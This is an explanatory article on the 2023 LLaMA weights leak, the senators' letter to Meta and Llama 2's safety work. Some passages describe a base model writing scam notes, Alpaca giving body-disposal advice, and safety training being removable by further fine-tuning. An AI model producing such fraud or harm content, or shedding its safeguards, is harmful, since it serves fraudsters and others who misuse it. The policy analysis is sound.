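# The June 2023 letter from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley to Meta about the LLaMA leak

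## How Meta released LLaMA and how the weights leaked

On 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's language model LLaMA. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Meta had offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February, and about a week later anyone could download it. The letter is still discussed in AI policy debates as an early attempt by members of Congress to hold a company accountable for losing control of a model.

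### What Meta released, and to whom

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic can run the model and alter it.

LLaMA was a family of four language models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers described them, gives their sizes as 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, which Meta rounded to 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. Training was expensive, with the largest model taking about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips, but copying a trained model costs almost nothing.

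The researchers had also made the unusual choice to train fairly small models on a great deal of text (1 trillion tokens for the two smaller ones, 1.4 trillion for the two larger), because a small model trained for longer takes less computing power to run than a larger one. The 13B model beat GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics chip. This mattered a good deal once the files leaked, because people with modest hardware could run a strong model.

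All four were base models, meaning that Meta had trained them only to continue text. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) called this kind of language model "a sentence completion engine". A user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to type the opening of one and let the model continue it, rather than just ask for one. Base models also had no training in refusing requests. Developers teach a model to answer questions and refuse requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI turned a GPT-3-type model into ChatGPT this way.

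OpenAI kept its models' weights private and sold API access, which let customers send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* pointed out that this let OpenAI control how people applied its models and filter out violent or sexual content. Meta chose a gated release, which was more open than OpenAI's approach but short of full publication. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the announcement of 24 February, offered the weights case by case, under a non-commercial licence, to academic researchers, people at government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories. Meta made the code for running the model available to everyone, along with a model card, a short document on a model's uses, tests and limits.

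Meta said it released LLaMA to help researchers. It argued that few people outside large companies could afford to train or run such models, and that this had slowed work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. It said the licence and the approval step were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The New York Times (2023), citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, later reported that Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted an open release. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, had reportedly warned Zuckerberg that it could draw the attention of regulators. According to the same report, Zuckerberg wanted a project out quickly as ChatGPT drew worldwide attention. The two accounts are compatible, since Meta could have wanted both better research and a faster way to catch up.

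How Meta vetted applicants is less clear. Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta's announcement listed who was eligible but didn't explain how the company would check. According to numerous Reddit comments cited by The Decoder, Meta gave access "without much questioning". This is thin evidence, though nothing firmer contradicts it. The New York Times reported that 4,000 outside researchers received LLaMA and that there were over 100,000 requests. The newspaper did not date these figures, so it is unclear how many people had the files when they leaked. Any recipient could copy the files, so even a few hundred would have been a lot of people to trust with them.

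### The leak and the takedowns

The weights appeared as a torrent, a download in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another's machines. Somebody posted the link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* all date this to Friday, 3 March 2023. The most detailed account, Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the 7B and 65B models in a thread for chatbot hobbyists at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. Time zones do not explain the difference, because at that hour it was also Thursday in Europe and America. Perhaps the post went up on 2 March and most people noticed on the 3rd. On either date,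 Meta's restrictions on access had lasted about a week.

On 3 March a user also posted the link on Meta's GitHub page, where the company had published LLaMA's code. Anyone can propose changes to a project on GitHub, and the user proposed adding the torrent to Meta's instructions to "save bandwidth". The proposal included Meta's application form, apparently to make fun of it. The next day, another proposal linked to copies on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

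The leaker had carelessly left aDownload link from Meta, meant only for them, in one of the torrent's files. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found the link while the torrent was downloading, and it still worked. Presser publicised it, and people could briefly download LLaMA at high speed from Meta's own servers. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Ninety minutes after that, Presser had copied everything to a commercial storage service and pointed a download script at the new location. Presser assumed that thousands of people then used it.

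Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak publicly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* has the fullest version of its response. In it, a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the release strategy as a balance of "responsibility and openness" and said Meta would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers. The company refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they came from. There is little doubt that they were genuine, since Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared them with the official files for The Verge and found that they matched.

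The people who downloaded the torrent circumvented Meta's approval process, but "circumvent" is a less accurate word for what the leaker did. If Presser's reading of the link is right, Meta had approved the leaker through that process. Such a process screens people before they get the file but doesn't control what they do with it afterwards.

Presser doubted that the leaker worked at Meta and thought the company could easily match the link against its records. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the torrent contained the leaker's unique identifier. None of the press accounts names the leaker, and it is unknown whether Meta ever traced the link privately.

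Meta requested takedowns in two rounds. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complied. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted a notice saying that Meta had complained of "unauthorized distribution". (Vice attributed this notice to GitHub, while other accounts place the removed copies on Hugging Face.) The second round targeted Presser's project, a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta asserted copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove the project and other users' copies of it. GitHub took down all 403 repositories in the network the next day, more than two weeks after the leak, but this removed copies of the script, not the weights.

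### Why Meta could not take the weights back

A torrent has no central server to switch off. Anyone who finishes the download can supply it to others, and a takedown notice can't remove copies on private disks. Presser wrote in *llama-dl* (shawwn), the page that accompanied the script, "The torrent isn't going anywhere." Copies also reappeared on the sites that had removed them. *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a Hugging Face page by Neko-Institute-of-Science, offers a converted version of the model and a torrent of all the sizes. The torrent is labelled 4 April 2023, about a month after Meta's first requests.

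The model also runs without any help from Meta, and needs no login or connection. A company that sells API access can close a customer's account, change its filters or withdraw the model, because every request passes through its machines. Meta could turn off only its own download link, and doing so gained the company an hour and a half.

After the leak, the only remaining control was the licence, which restrained only people willing to obey it. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the model had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter account of the episode, made a similar complaint but in favour of wider release, arguing that Meta's terms would hold back conscientious researchers but not bad actors.

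For a few days, hardware looked like a better barrier than the law. Meta's weights used 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, so the 65-billion-parameter model took up about 130 gigabytes. The same calculation gives 234.8 gigabytes for all four models, which have 117.4 billion parameters in total, and Presser's page lists the full download as 235,164,838,073 bytes. To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold the whole file in memory, and 130 gigabytes is too much for even an 80-gigabyte A100 GPU. Stella Biderman, the director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that these demands would be the "number one constraint" on use of the model.

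Quantisation gets round this by storing each weight less precisely. At 8 bits the largest model shrinks to about 65 gigabytes, and one user reported running it on a single rented A100 for $1.50 an hour. At 4 bits each weight can take only 16 values, and the file is a quarter of its original size. At half a byte per weight, a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

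| Model | Parameters | File at 16 bits | File at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 26.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 65.0 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 130.4 GB | 32.6 GB |

Quantised files are in practice somewhat larger than this, because they also store a scaling number for each small block of weights.

### llama.cpp and Alpaca

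On 10 March, two days after The Verge published Biderman's remark, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a free program written to run LLaMA on a MacBook at 4-bit precision. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, put the 7B file at 4 gigabytes and the 13B file at just under 8. Willison had the smaller model running on a laptop that night and the larger one by the next morning, and had expected to wait a few more years for this. Another developer got the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, on 12 March, and somebody ran it on a phone the next day. These were too slow to be practical, at about 10 and 26 seconds per token, but the laptop version was usable. Willison concluded that the limited control companies like OpenAI had over the use of their models did not exist for LLaMA.

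People immediately disagreed about how much harm the leak would cause. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", while the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded to such warnings that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models. In one early embarrassment, Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the 13B model into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said that the copy was a legitimate download rather than a leaked one.

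LLaMA still only completed sentences, but on 13 March Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* that it could be cheaply trained to follow instructions. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on these examples, which took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison of answers to everyday requests such as writing emails, the new model, Alpaca, won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

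That score should be read with some caution. The judges were the five student authors, the test covered only single exchanges, and Alpaca often stated falsehoods with confidence, such as misnaming the capital of Tanzania. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a senior author, also told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of the performance came from LLaMA itself. Meta had already paid for the hard part, training LLaMA, and turning it from a text-completer into a model that follows instructions cost a few hundred dollars.

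Taori and colleagues at Stanford barred commercial use of Alpaca, said that they had not designed adequate safety measures, and withheld its weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They put a content filter on their public demonstration and later took the demonstration down, partly because the filter was inadequate. They published the training data and the recipe because they judged that the benefit to research outweighed the risk, but acknowledged that users who trained their own models could get round the safeguards. With LLaMA's weights in circulation, anyone who could rent the chips could try to train one. By early April a re-creation called Alpaca-LoRA was available, and its makers said that it would run on a Raspberry Pi with 4 gigabytes of memory, which then sold for $55.

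## What the letter argued and asked

Blumenthal and Hawley signed the five-page letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) as the subcommittee's two leaders. They gave Zuckerberg nine days, until 15 June, to answer nine questions, and said the answers would help Congress as it considered legislation on AI. Zuckerberg had no legal duty to reply, because the letter was a request and not a subpoena, which a Senate committee can issue to compel a company to hand over documents. The senators named no penalty for ignoring the letter, and they did not ask Meta to withdraw LLaMA or to stop releasing models.

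Three weeks earlier, on 16 May, the same subcommittee had heard testimony from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University, but nobody from Meta. Altman had agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI, VentureBeat reported. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), Hawley's office presented the letter as a follow-up to that hearing.

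### The benefits and risks of openness

Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged the benefits of openness before they criticised it. They called open source software and data "an extraordinary resource" for science, and wrote that many experts "compellingly argue" that open access helps make models safe because more people can find and fix flaws. Researchers who have the full model can do work that is harder with closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The senators also worried that if a few companies held all the expertise and the best models, they could entrench themselves and stifle innovation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made much the same point a few weeks earlier in a New York Times interview republished by the NZ Herald. He asked whether people wanted every AI system to be controlled by "a couple of powerful American companies".

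The senators objected that a company can correct a closed model after release, but nobody can correct every copy of an open one. Open models, they wrote, "will always be available to bad actors". Meta's failed takedowns in March support this. They limited the claim to "this stage of technology's development", so it was a judgment about 2023 that they could later revise. They also called LLaMA "open source", which it was not, since Meta's licence barred commercial use and the company chose who could have the weights. That error doesn't affect their argument, because after the leak people could get LLaMA as easily as any open model.

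Their evidence that openness makes abuse worse was weaker. Their first example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released openly in 2022. The senators wrote that people had used it to make pornographic deepfakes of real people, "which disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". They misread their source, a Fast Company article whose headline gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. That figure comes from a 2019 count of about 14,700 videos by the security company Deeptrace. Deeptrace looked at gender separately, in a sample that, according to Vice, included 7,144 videos from five pornography sites. Quartz reported that women were the subjects of virtually all the pornographic videos, so the senators understated their point. Dawson (2019) had made the same mistake in the magazine Dazed.

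The larger flaw is that Deeptrace counted videos, while Stable Diffusion makes still images and didn't exist until three years later. In 2019, making a high-quality deepfake still took skill and experience (Fortune, 2019). The figure therefore can't show how much an open image generator adds to the problem.

The senators' other examples concerned ChatGPT. They wrote that people had misused it for malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children, and argued that open models would be worse. For most of these examples they cited a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol explained that its criminal use cases came from workshops with its own experts, in a passage reposted by the SCARS Institute, an anti-scam group. The use cases are therefore better evidence of what criminals could do with ChatGPT than of what they had done. Europol also tried them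 on the newer GPT-4 and found that they all still worked. OpenAI could correct its models, as the senators argued, but it had not yet corrected these problems.

### LLaMA beside ChatGPT

The senators then compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. They wrote that ChatGPT would refuse a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son who is in trouble and needs money, while LLaMA would produce the note, along with "other answers involving self-harm, crime, and antisemitism". The senators footnoted much of their letter but gave no source for this test, and didn't say who had run it or on which of the four LLaMA models.

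The result is still believable, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse anything, and Touvron and colleagues reported that the largest model could follow basic instructions even without fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights could probably get a usable scam letter by asking for one, without having to trick the model. This difference from ChatGPT matters to people worried about fraud.

The letter's comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT doesn't show that Meta had built an unusually dangerous model, because LLaMA was a base model and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. A fairer test would have used OpenAI's model before that training. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* repeated the comparison without mentioning this difference. Training LLaMA to refuse may not have helped much either, since anyone with the weights could have fine-tuned the model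 again, and Alpaca had shown that fine-tuning was cheap.

The senators cited Alpaca, the Stanford model built on LLaMA, as one of their examples. They wrote that Stanford took it down "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses". Stanford ended the public demonstration on 21 March, eight days after announcing the model. Taori and colleagues gave different reasons, saying that the demonstration had mostly served its purpose, that hosting it cost money, and that the content filters were inadequate. The senators relied on Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to 'Hallucinations' and Rising Costs*, which listed hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the causes. But the Stanford statement that Gizmodo quoted doesn't mention them, and Gizmodo admitted that there was "no word about exactly what went wrong".

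The "troubling responses" have better support. According to the New York Times article in the NZ Herald, Stanford researcher Moussa Doumbouya got the system to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to generate comments supporting Hitler's views. In a private chat with other researchers, he compared a public release to leaving a grenade in a grocery store for any shopper to pick up. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, told the newspaper that the team took the demonstration down because it was increasingly worried about misuse. So the senators had the safety concerns roughly right but left out the cost. They also missed how well the episode supported their argument. Stanford could take down the demonstration because it controlled access, but the training data, the code and LLaMA all stayed online.

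The letter gave only one example of the public using LLaMA itself, and it was rather mild. The senators wrote that people had used the model to "generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder". Their source was Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook's Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, which described a channel on the Discord server of Alfredo Ortega, the engineer behind the LLaMA chatbot. Members asked the bot for profile text and opening lines, and got suggestions such as "Hey, I like your dog. Wanna get a drink sometime?" They had to paste these into Tinder by hand. Ortega thought it was "just a matter of time" before somebody automated the process, which means nobody in the channel had done so yet. Vice's reporters got better profiles from GPT-4 than from the LLaMA bot, so the example is poor evidence that open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

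### What Meta should have known

The senators concluded that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and must have foreseen abuse, because the protections seemed minimal. This inference is sensible, at least about the model's spread, since a single recipient could have passed the files on.

The senators were less careful in describing the release. They first wrote that Meta had offered LLaMA to approved researchers, and later that it had distributed the model in an "unrestrained and permissive manner". Both descriptions can be true only if approval was close to a formality. Hawley's office took that view in its press release, which said that Meta had "purported" to limit access and that its vetting appeared to have been minimal. The senators had no figures on the vetting and asked for them in their first question.

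The senators also wrote that Meta had "described the release as a leak", and put the word in quotation marks in their opening sentence. Journalists had called it a leak, but Meta's known statements from before the letter don't use the word. In March the company told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process. Its takedown notice to GitHub, copied on GitHub Gist, refers to "unauthorized distribution". In a later statement to Vice it said only that it had released LLaMA for research and investigated suspected breaches of the licence.

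The senators used the word to suggest that Meta was being disingenuous. In the same sentence they wrote that Meta's chief AI scientist "has stated that open models are key to its commercial success", again without a footnote. The closest match is LeCun's prediction in the New York Times interview that "the platform that will win will be the open one", which didn't mention Meta's revenue. The senators' paraphrase is still a plausible reading, because the newspaper explained that Meta could entrench itself if developers everywhere built on its tools. But a company can want open models to win without wanting its own research model to leak.

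### The model card and the paper

The most serious charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. The senators based this on the model card and research paper that Meta had published with LLaMA. They wrote that in these documents Meta "stunningly" appeared "not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release".

The model card does have a section headed "Ethical considerations". In Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card*, a copy of which survives on Hugging Face, the section has five short entries:

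- **Data:** Most of the training text came from the web and contained offensive and biased material, so Meta expected the model to show the same biases.
- **Human life:** Meta did not intend the model to inform decisions about "matters central to human life".
- **Mitigations:** Meta had filtered web pages by how close they were to Wikipedia's text and references.
- **Risks and harms:** The model could generate harmful, offensive or biased content and false information.
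- **Use cases:** Developers should not build applications on LLaMA without first investigating and reducing the risks, which included the "generation of misinformation".

Meta came closest to discussing deliberate misuse in the card when it mentioned misinformation. It did not mention fraud, spam, malware or harassment, or discuss what might happen if the weights reached people it had not approved. The one mitigation was largely a quality filter, since pages that resemble Wikipedia tend to be better written.

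Touvron and colleagues gave more detail in the paper's section on bias, toxicity and misinformation, which reports four standard tests. In the first, they gave the models about 100,000 opening phrases to complete, and an automatic service scored each completion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The largest model averaged 0.128, and did slightly worse, at 0.141, when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion. The second test measured how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a matching sentence without the stereotype. LLaMA did so 66.6% of the time, about the same as GPT-3 at 67.2%.

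The other two tests concerned gender and truthfulness. Asked whom a pronoun referred to, the largest model was right 72.1% of the time for "he", "him" and "his", but 63.3% when the answer went against the usual gender of an occupation. It gave truthful answers to 57% of a set of questions designed to draw out false ones, against 28% for GPT-3. The senators' description of all the tests as "technical measurements of bias" was too narrow, but Touvron and colleagues wrote that the tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

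All four tests measure what a model tends to produce, not how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm, such as a fraudster writing to thousands of people. The researchers did not discuss such people or the chance that the weights would spread. The only warning on either subject is in an appendix of sample outputs. The researchers had prompted a fine-tuned version of LLaMA to write an email about using language models responsibly, and its output mentions "malicious purposes" and advises readers to "avoid spreading such models without appropriate precautions and warnings".

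The senators were right that Meta had published nothing on the ethics of the release itself, but wrong if they meant that it had ignored ethics altogether. They also had a point in contrasting this with OpenAI's fuller documentation of GPT-4's risks, although OpenAI was by then becoming secretive about how it built its models, while Touvron and colleagues described LLaMA's construction in detail. Neither document shows whether Meta assessed the risks privately. The senators wrote "appears" each time they made the charge, and they raised the matter with Zuckerberg in their first question.

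### The nine questions

Question 1, by far the longest, was about risk assessment and vetting. The senators asked what Meta had done before the release to assess how likely LLaMA was to reach unauthorised people, and what would happen if it did. In five sub-questions they asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, which technical and administrative safeguards it had used, and how it had weighed the risk of a leak against the benefit to safety research. They also asked whom Meta had consulted, inside and outside the company, and which other protections it had considered. An outsider could not answer any of this properly from the published documents. The New York Times later provided some of the answers, reporting 4,000 recipients and resistance from Meta's legal and policy teams.

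In question 2 the senators asked what Meta had done since the release to limit the damage. They asked how it was tracking the distribution, alteration and use of LLaMA, including in fraud and spam aimed at users of its own platforms, and requested copies of any takedown notices or legal letters. Meta had already sent takedown notices and could easily supply copies. Tracking what people did with the model was much harder, because LLaMA runs without any connection to Meta. The company could still look for scams on Facebook and Instagram, which few other AI developers could do, but it would have struggled to tell which model had written a message.

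In question 3, the senators asked what Meta had done, during training or afterwards, to prevent responses that people could use for fraud, self-harm or cybercrime. Meta AI had more or less answered this in the model card, where it stated that it had not trained the model with human feedback and that LLaMA could therefore produce toxic or offensive content.

The next four questions were about policy on future releases. The senators asked whether Meta had changed its practices because of the leak and what it had learned (question 4), and whether it had considered other ways of working with researchers (question 5). They suggested API access or a sandbox, an environment on Meta's own machines where researchers could run the model but not take it away. Either would have left no file to leak, but would also have limited researchers to whatever tools Meta provided for studying the weights directly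 or retraining the model. The senators had praised that kind of research earlier in the letter, and they seem to have recognised the tension, because they went on to ask when Meta thought full access was necessary.

In question 6, the senators asked whether Meta had a policy on which models were too risky to make public, based for instance on a model's capabilities or number of parameters. The number of parameters would have been a poor guide. The senators wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in "its size and sophistication". They were right about the sophistication, but BLOOM, which an international group of researchers had published in 2022, was larger, with about 175 billion parameters compared with 65 billion for the largest LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues considered their largest model, but not BLOOM, competitive with the best models of the time. A limit of 100 billion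 parameters would have prevented BLOOM's release but allowed the release of every version of LLaMA.

In question 7 the senators asked how Meta evaluated risks and precautions before releasing any sophisticated model. They also asked whether it could publish this information in a form like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a long report on that model's risks, tests and safeguards. Question 7 was the closest they came to asking Meta for a specific change.

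The last two questions were about personal data and had little to do with the leak. The senators had reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In question 8 they asked whether Meta had trained LLaMA on any data from, or derived from, users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Touvron and colleagues had reported that 82% of the training mix came from two collections of web pages, and the rest from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. None of these is a Meta product, although a large crawl of the web could include posts that users had made public.

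In Question 9, the senators asked more broadly when Meta used personal data for AI research, including for models it shared with outsiders. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 4, released in 2025, on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI assistant.

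## What Meta said and did afterwards

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, VentureBeat reported. On 8 June, two days after the senators sent it, he told a company-wide meeting that Meta was still committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. According to Axios' *Meta plans to put AI everywhere on its platforms* (2023), he also recommitted the company to publishing its research and sharing AI technology with open-source developers.

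Most of the meeting was about products. Zuckerberg said that Meta would build generative AI into all of them, and that chatbots with distinct personalities would come first to Messenger and WhatsApp. According to VentureBeat, he also showed an internal "Agents Playground" where staff could try out such chatbots running on LLaMA. Meta had presented the model in February as a tool for researchers, and by June its staff were building product prototypes on it.

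### No published reply

Neither Meta nor the senators appear to have published a written reply to the nine questions. Blumenthal mentioned the letter at the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July 2023 but didn't say whether Meta had answered it. The official record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists the witnesses' statements and one newspaper article, but nothing from Meta. The company may still have replied privately or briefed the senators' staff, since neither side had to publish the answer.

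Zuckerberg came closest to a public answer in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that came out the same week, though he may have recorded it before he saw the letter. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, he argued that open release was the best course for now because existing systems were still limited and LLaMA was much smaller than the best models of OpenAI and Google. He accepted that Meta would have to think again if AI approached superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of people.

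He was also more open about the leak than Meta's spokespeople had been in March. He told Fridman that "it did leave the building" because Meta had shared LLaMA with so many researchers, and added that reputable companies had generally respected the ban on commercial use. When Fridman asked what Meta had learned about releasing a model safely, Zuckerberg talked about the fine-tuning methods that outside developers had tried on LLaMA. He did not mention vetting applicants or securing the files, the subjects of the senators' first question.

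### Llama 2

About a week after the letter, The Information reported that Meta was working on a version of LLaMA that businesses could use. VentureBeat, which relayed the report, presented the plan as going ahead despite the senators' inquiry.

Meta (2023) released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter. Researchers and businesses could download the weights for free, and could also get the model through Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face. The senators had suggested in question 5 that Meta keep the weights on its own machines, but Meta did the opposite. Llama 2 could not leak as LLaMA had, because Meta no longer tried to restrict access to a chosen group.

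Meta argued that releasing the model openly was safer, because thousands of developers could test it and find its flaws. The senators had called much the same argument compelling. In a Facebook post quoted by Fortune (2023), Zuckerberg also wrote that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress".

Meta relied on rules and advice instead of vetting. According to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023), Meta's acceptable use policy barred people from using Llama 2 for illegal purposes or to harass, mislead or defraud others. These were among the abuses the senators had listed. But a fraudster who has the weights can ignore the policy, just as they could ignore LLaMA's licence.

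The advice was in a Responsible Use Guide for developers. *Responsible Use* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank New America, concluded that Meta was "placing a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" and that the guide was too vague. The guide had only a paragraph on defining a product's purpose, although a chatbot that answers only questions about colleges, for example, is much easier to protect than one that will discuss anything. The commentary credited Meta with thinking hard about abuse, but the guide could only help developers who already wanted to prevent it.

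### The safety tests

*Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's safety work in much more detail than the LLaMA paper did. Meta tested the base models separately from the chat versions, which it had fine-tuned for conversation.

The base models were not clearly safer than LLaMA. The researchers highlighted the smallest one, which they described as 21.37% more truthful and informative than its predecessor and 7.61% less toxic. In absolute terms, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 27.4% to 33.3%, and the share of toxic outputs fell from 23.0% to 21.25%. The largest model was only slightly more truthful than the largest LLaMA (50.2% against 48.7%), and it was more toxic (24.6% against 21.8%).

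The researchers suspected that they had caused this by not filtering the training text aggressively. They had avoided heavy filtering because a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it, and because heavy filters can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. They warned that the base models needed further safeguards before anyone deployed them.

Meta did most of the safety work on the chat versions. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers, on subjects such as theft, self-harm and medical advice, and then wrote the safe answers the model should give. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the safest of several answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers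 that the reward model scores highly. Meta also generated some safer answers by putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before the prompt, and trained the model to answer that way without the instruction.

One of the paper's examples closely resembles the senators' test, in which LLaMA wrote a note from a son who needed money. Given a prompt for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of the chat model wrote one from a sender who claimed to be stranded after a robbery. A later version, after safety training, refused and called the request unethical.

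The researchers also checked whether this training made the model less useful. They trained six versions with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, and kept about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour in each. Safety scores improved greatly as they added data, while average helpfulness stayed about the same. These scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test. Human raters also looked for safety violations in answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, according to *Llama 2*, and Meta commissioned third parties to attack the fine-tuned models.

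The researchers also reported that the chat model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It refused much more often on 210 harmless requests they had written to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Llama We Doing This Again?*, called the 0.05% figure "clearly very false" and said that early public testing had quickly revealed problems. The figure and those test results could both be accurate, because people who test a new chatbot tend to try borderline requests, which the figure doesn't cover.

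The same post made a more serious objection, that Meta could neither withdraw the model nor fully patch it. The senators had said this of open models in general, and Llama 2's safety training did not change it. Meta published the base models alongside the chat versions, so anyone who disliked the refusals could start from weights without the safety training or fine-tune the chat version again. The training made Llama 2 safer for ordinary users and for companies building products on it, but did much less to stop the spammers and criminals the senators had in mind.

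### Blumenthal's verdict

Blumenthal discussed Llama 2 near the end of the hearing on 25 July, a week after the model's release, with nobody from Meta there to respond. He said Meta had put out the first version "with not much consideration of risk". The second, he said, "had more documentation of its safety work", but Meta's business decisions "may have been driving its agenda". He cited the letter as an example of his cooperation with Hawley, then asked the witnesses about open models in general.

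He was right about the documentation. He gave no evidence about Meta's motives, but Meta had been fairly open about its commercial interest. Zuckerberg had told Fridman that LLaMA or its successor would be "the engine that powers" AI agents for small businesses and content creators on Meta's apps, and Meta had released Llama 2 for commercial use with Microsoft as its preferred partner. A company can also have business reasons to make a model safer, since few businesses would want to build on a model that gives their customers insulting replies.

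There is no evidence that the letter led Meta to do the extra safety work. In the Fridman interview, which took place no more than two days after the letter, Zuckerberg said Meta was already working on the next version's safety. The senators may have influenced how much Meta published about that work, but nobody involved seems to have said so.

### When Meta would withhold a model

In question 6, the senators had asked whether Meta had a policy on which models were too risky to make public. In 2023 the public had only general remarks like Zuckerberg's about superintelligence. Meta published a fuller answer, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. It covers catastrophic harm from cyberattacks, including automated fraud on a very large scale, and from chemical and biological weapons.

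The framework sorts models by how much they would add to an attacker's existing abilities. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the listed catastrophic scenarios, Meta rates the risk as critical and stops development. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta rates the risk as high, keeps the model inside the company and tries to reduce the danger. Meta may release lower-rated models with suitable precautions.

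This is a better test than the number of parameters, which the senators had offered as one possibility, but it is narrower than their concerns. LLaMA would almost certainly have passed it, because convincing scam letters and harassing messages can do a good deal of harm without causing a catastrophe. Meta also had a more direct reason than the letter to write such a policy, since it and other AI companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks of this kind.

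Meta then moved away from open weights for a time, apparently more for business reasons than because of the framework. Fortune (2026) dated the change to 2025, when Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Wang's group released its first major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private. Meta used the model in its own assistant and offered selected partners a private preview through an API. Fortune (2026) called this release even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

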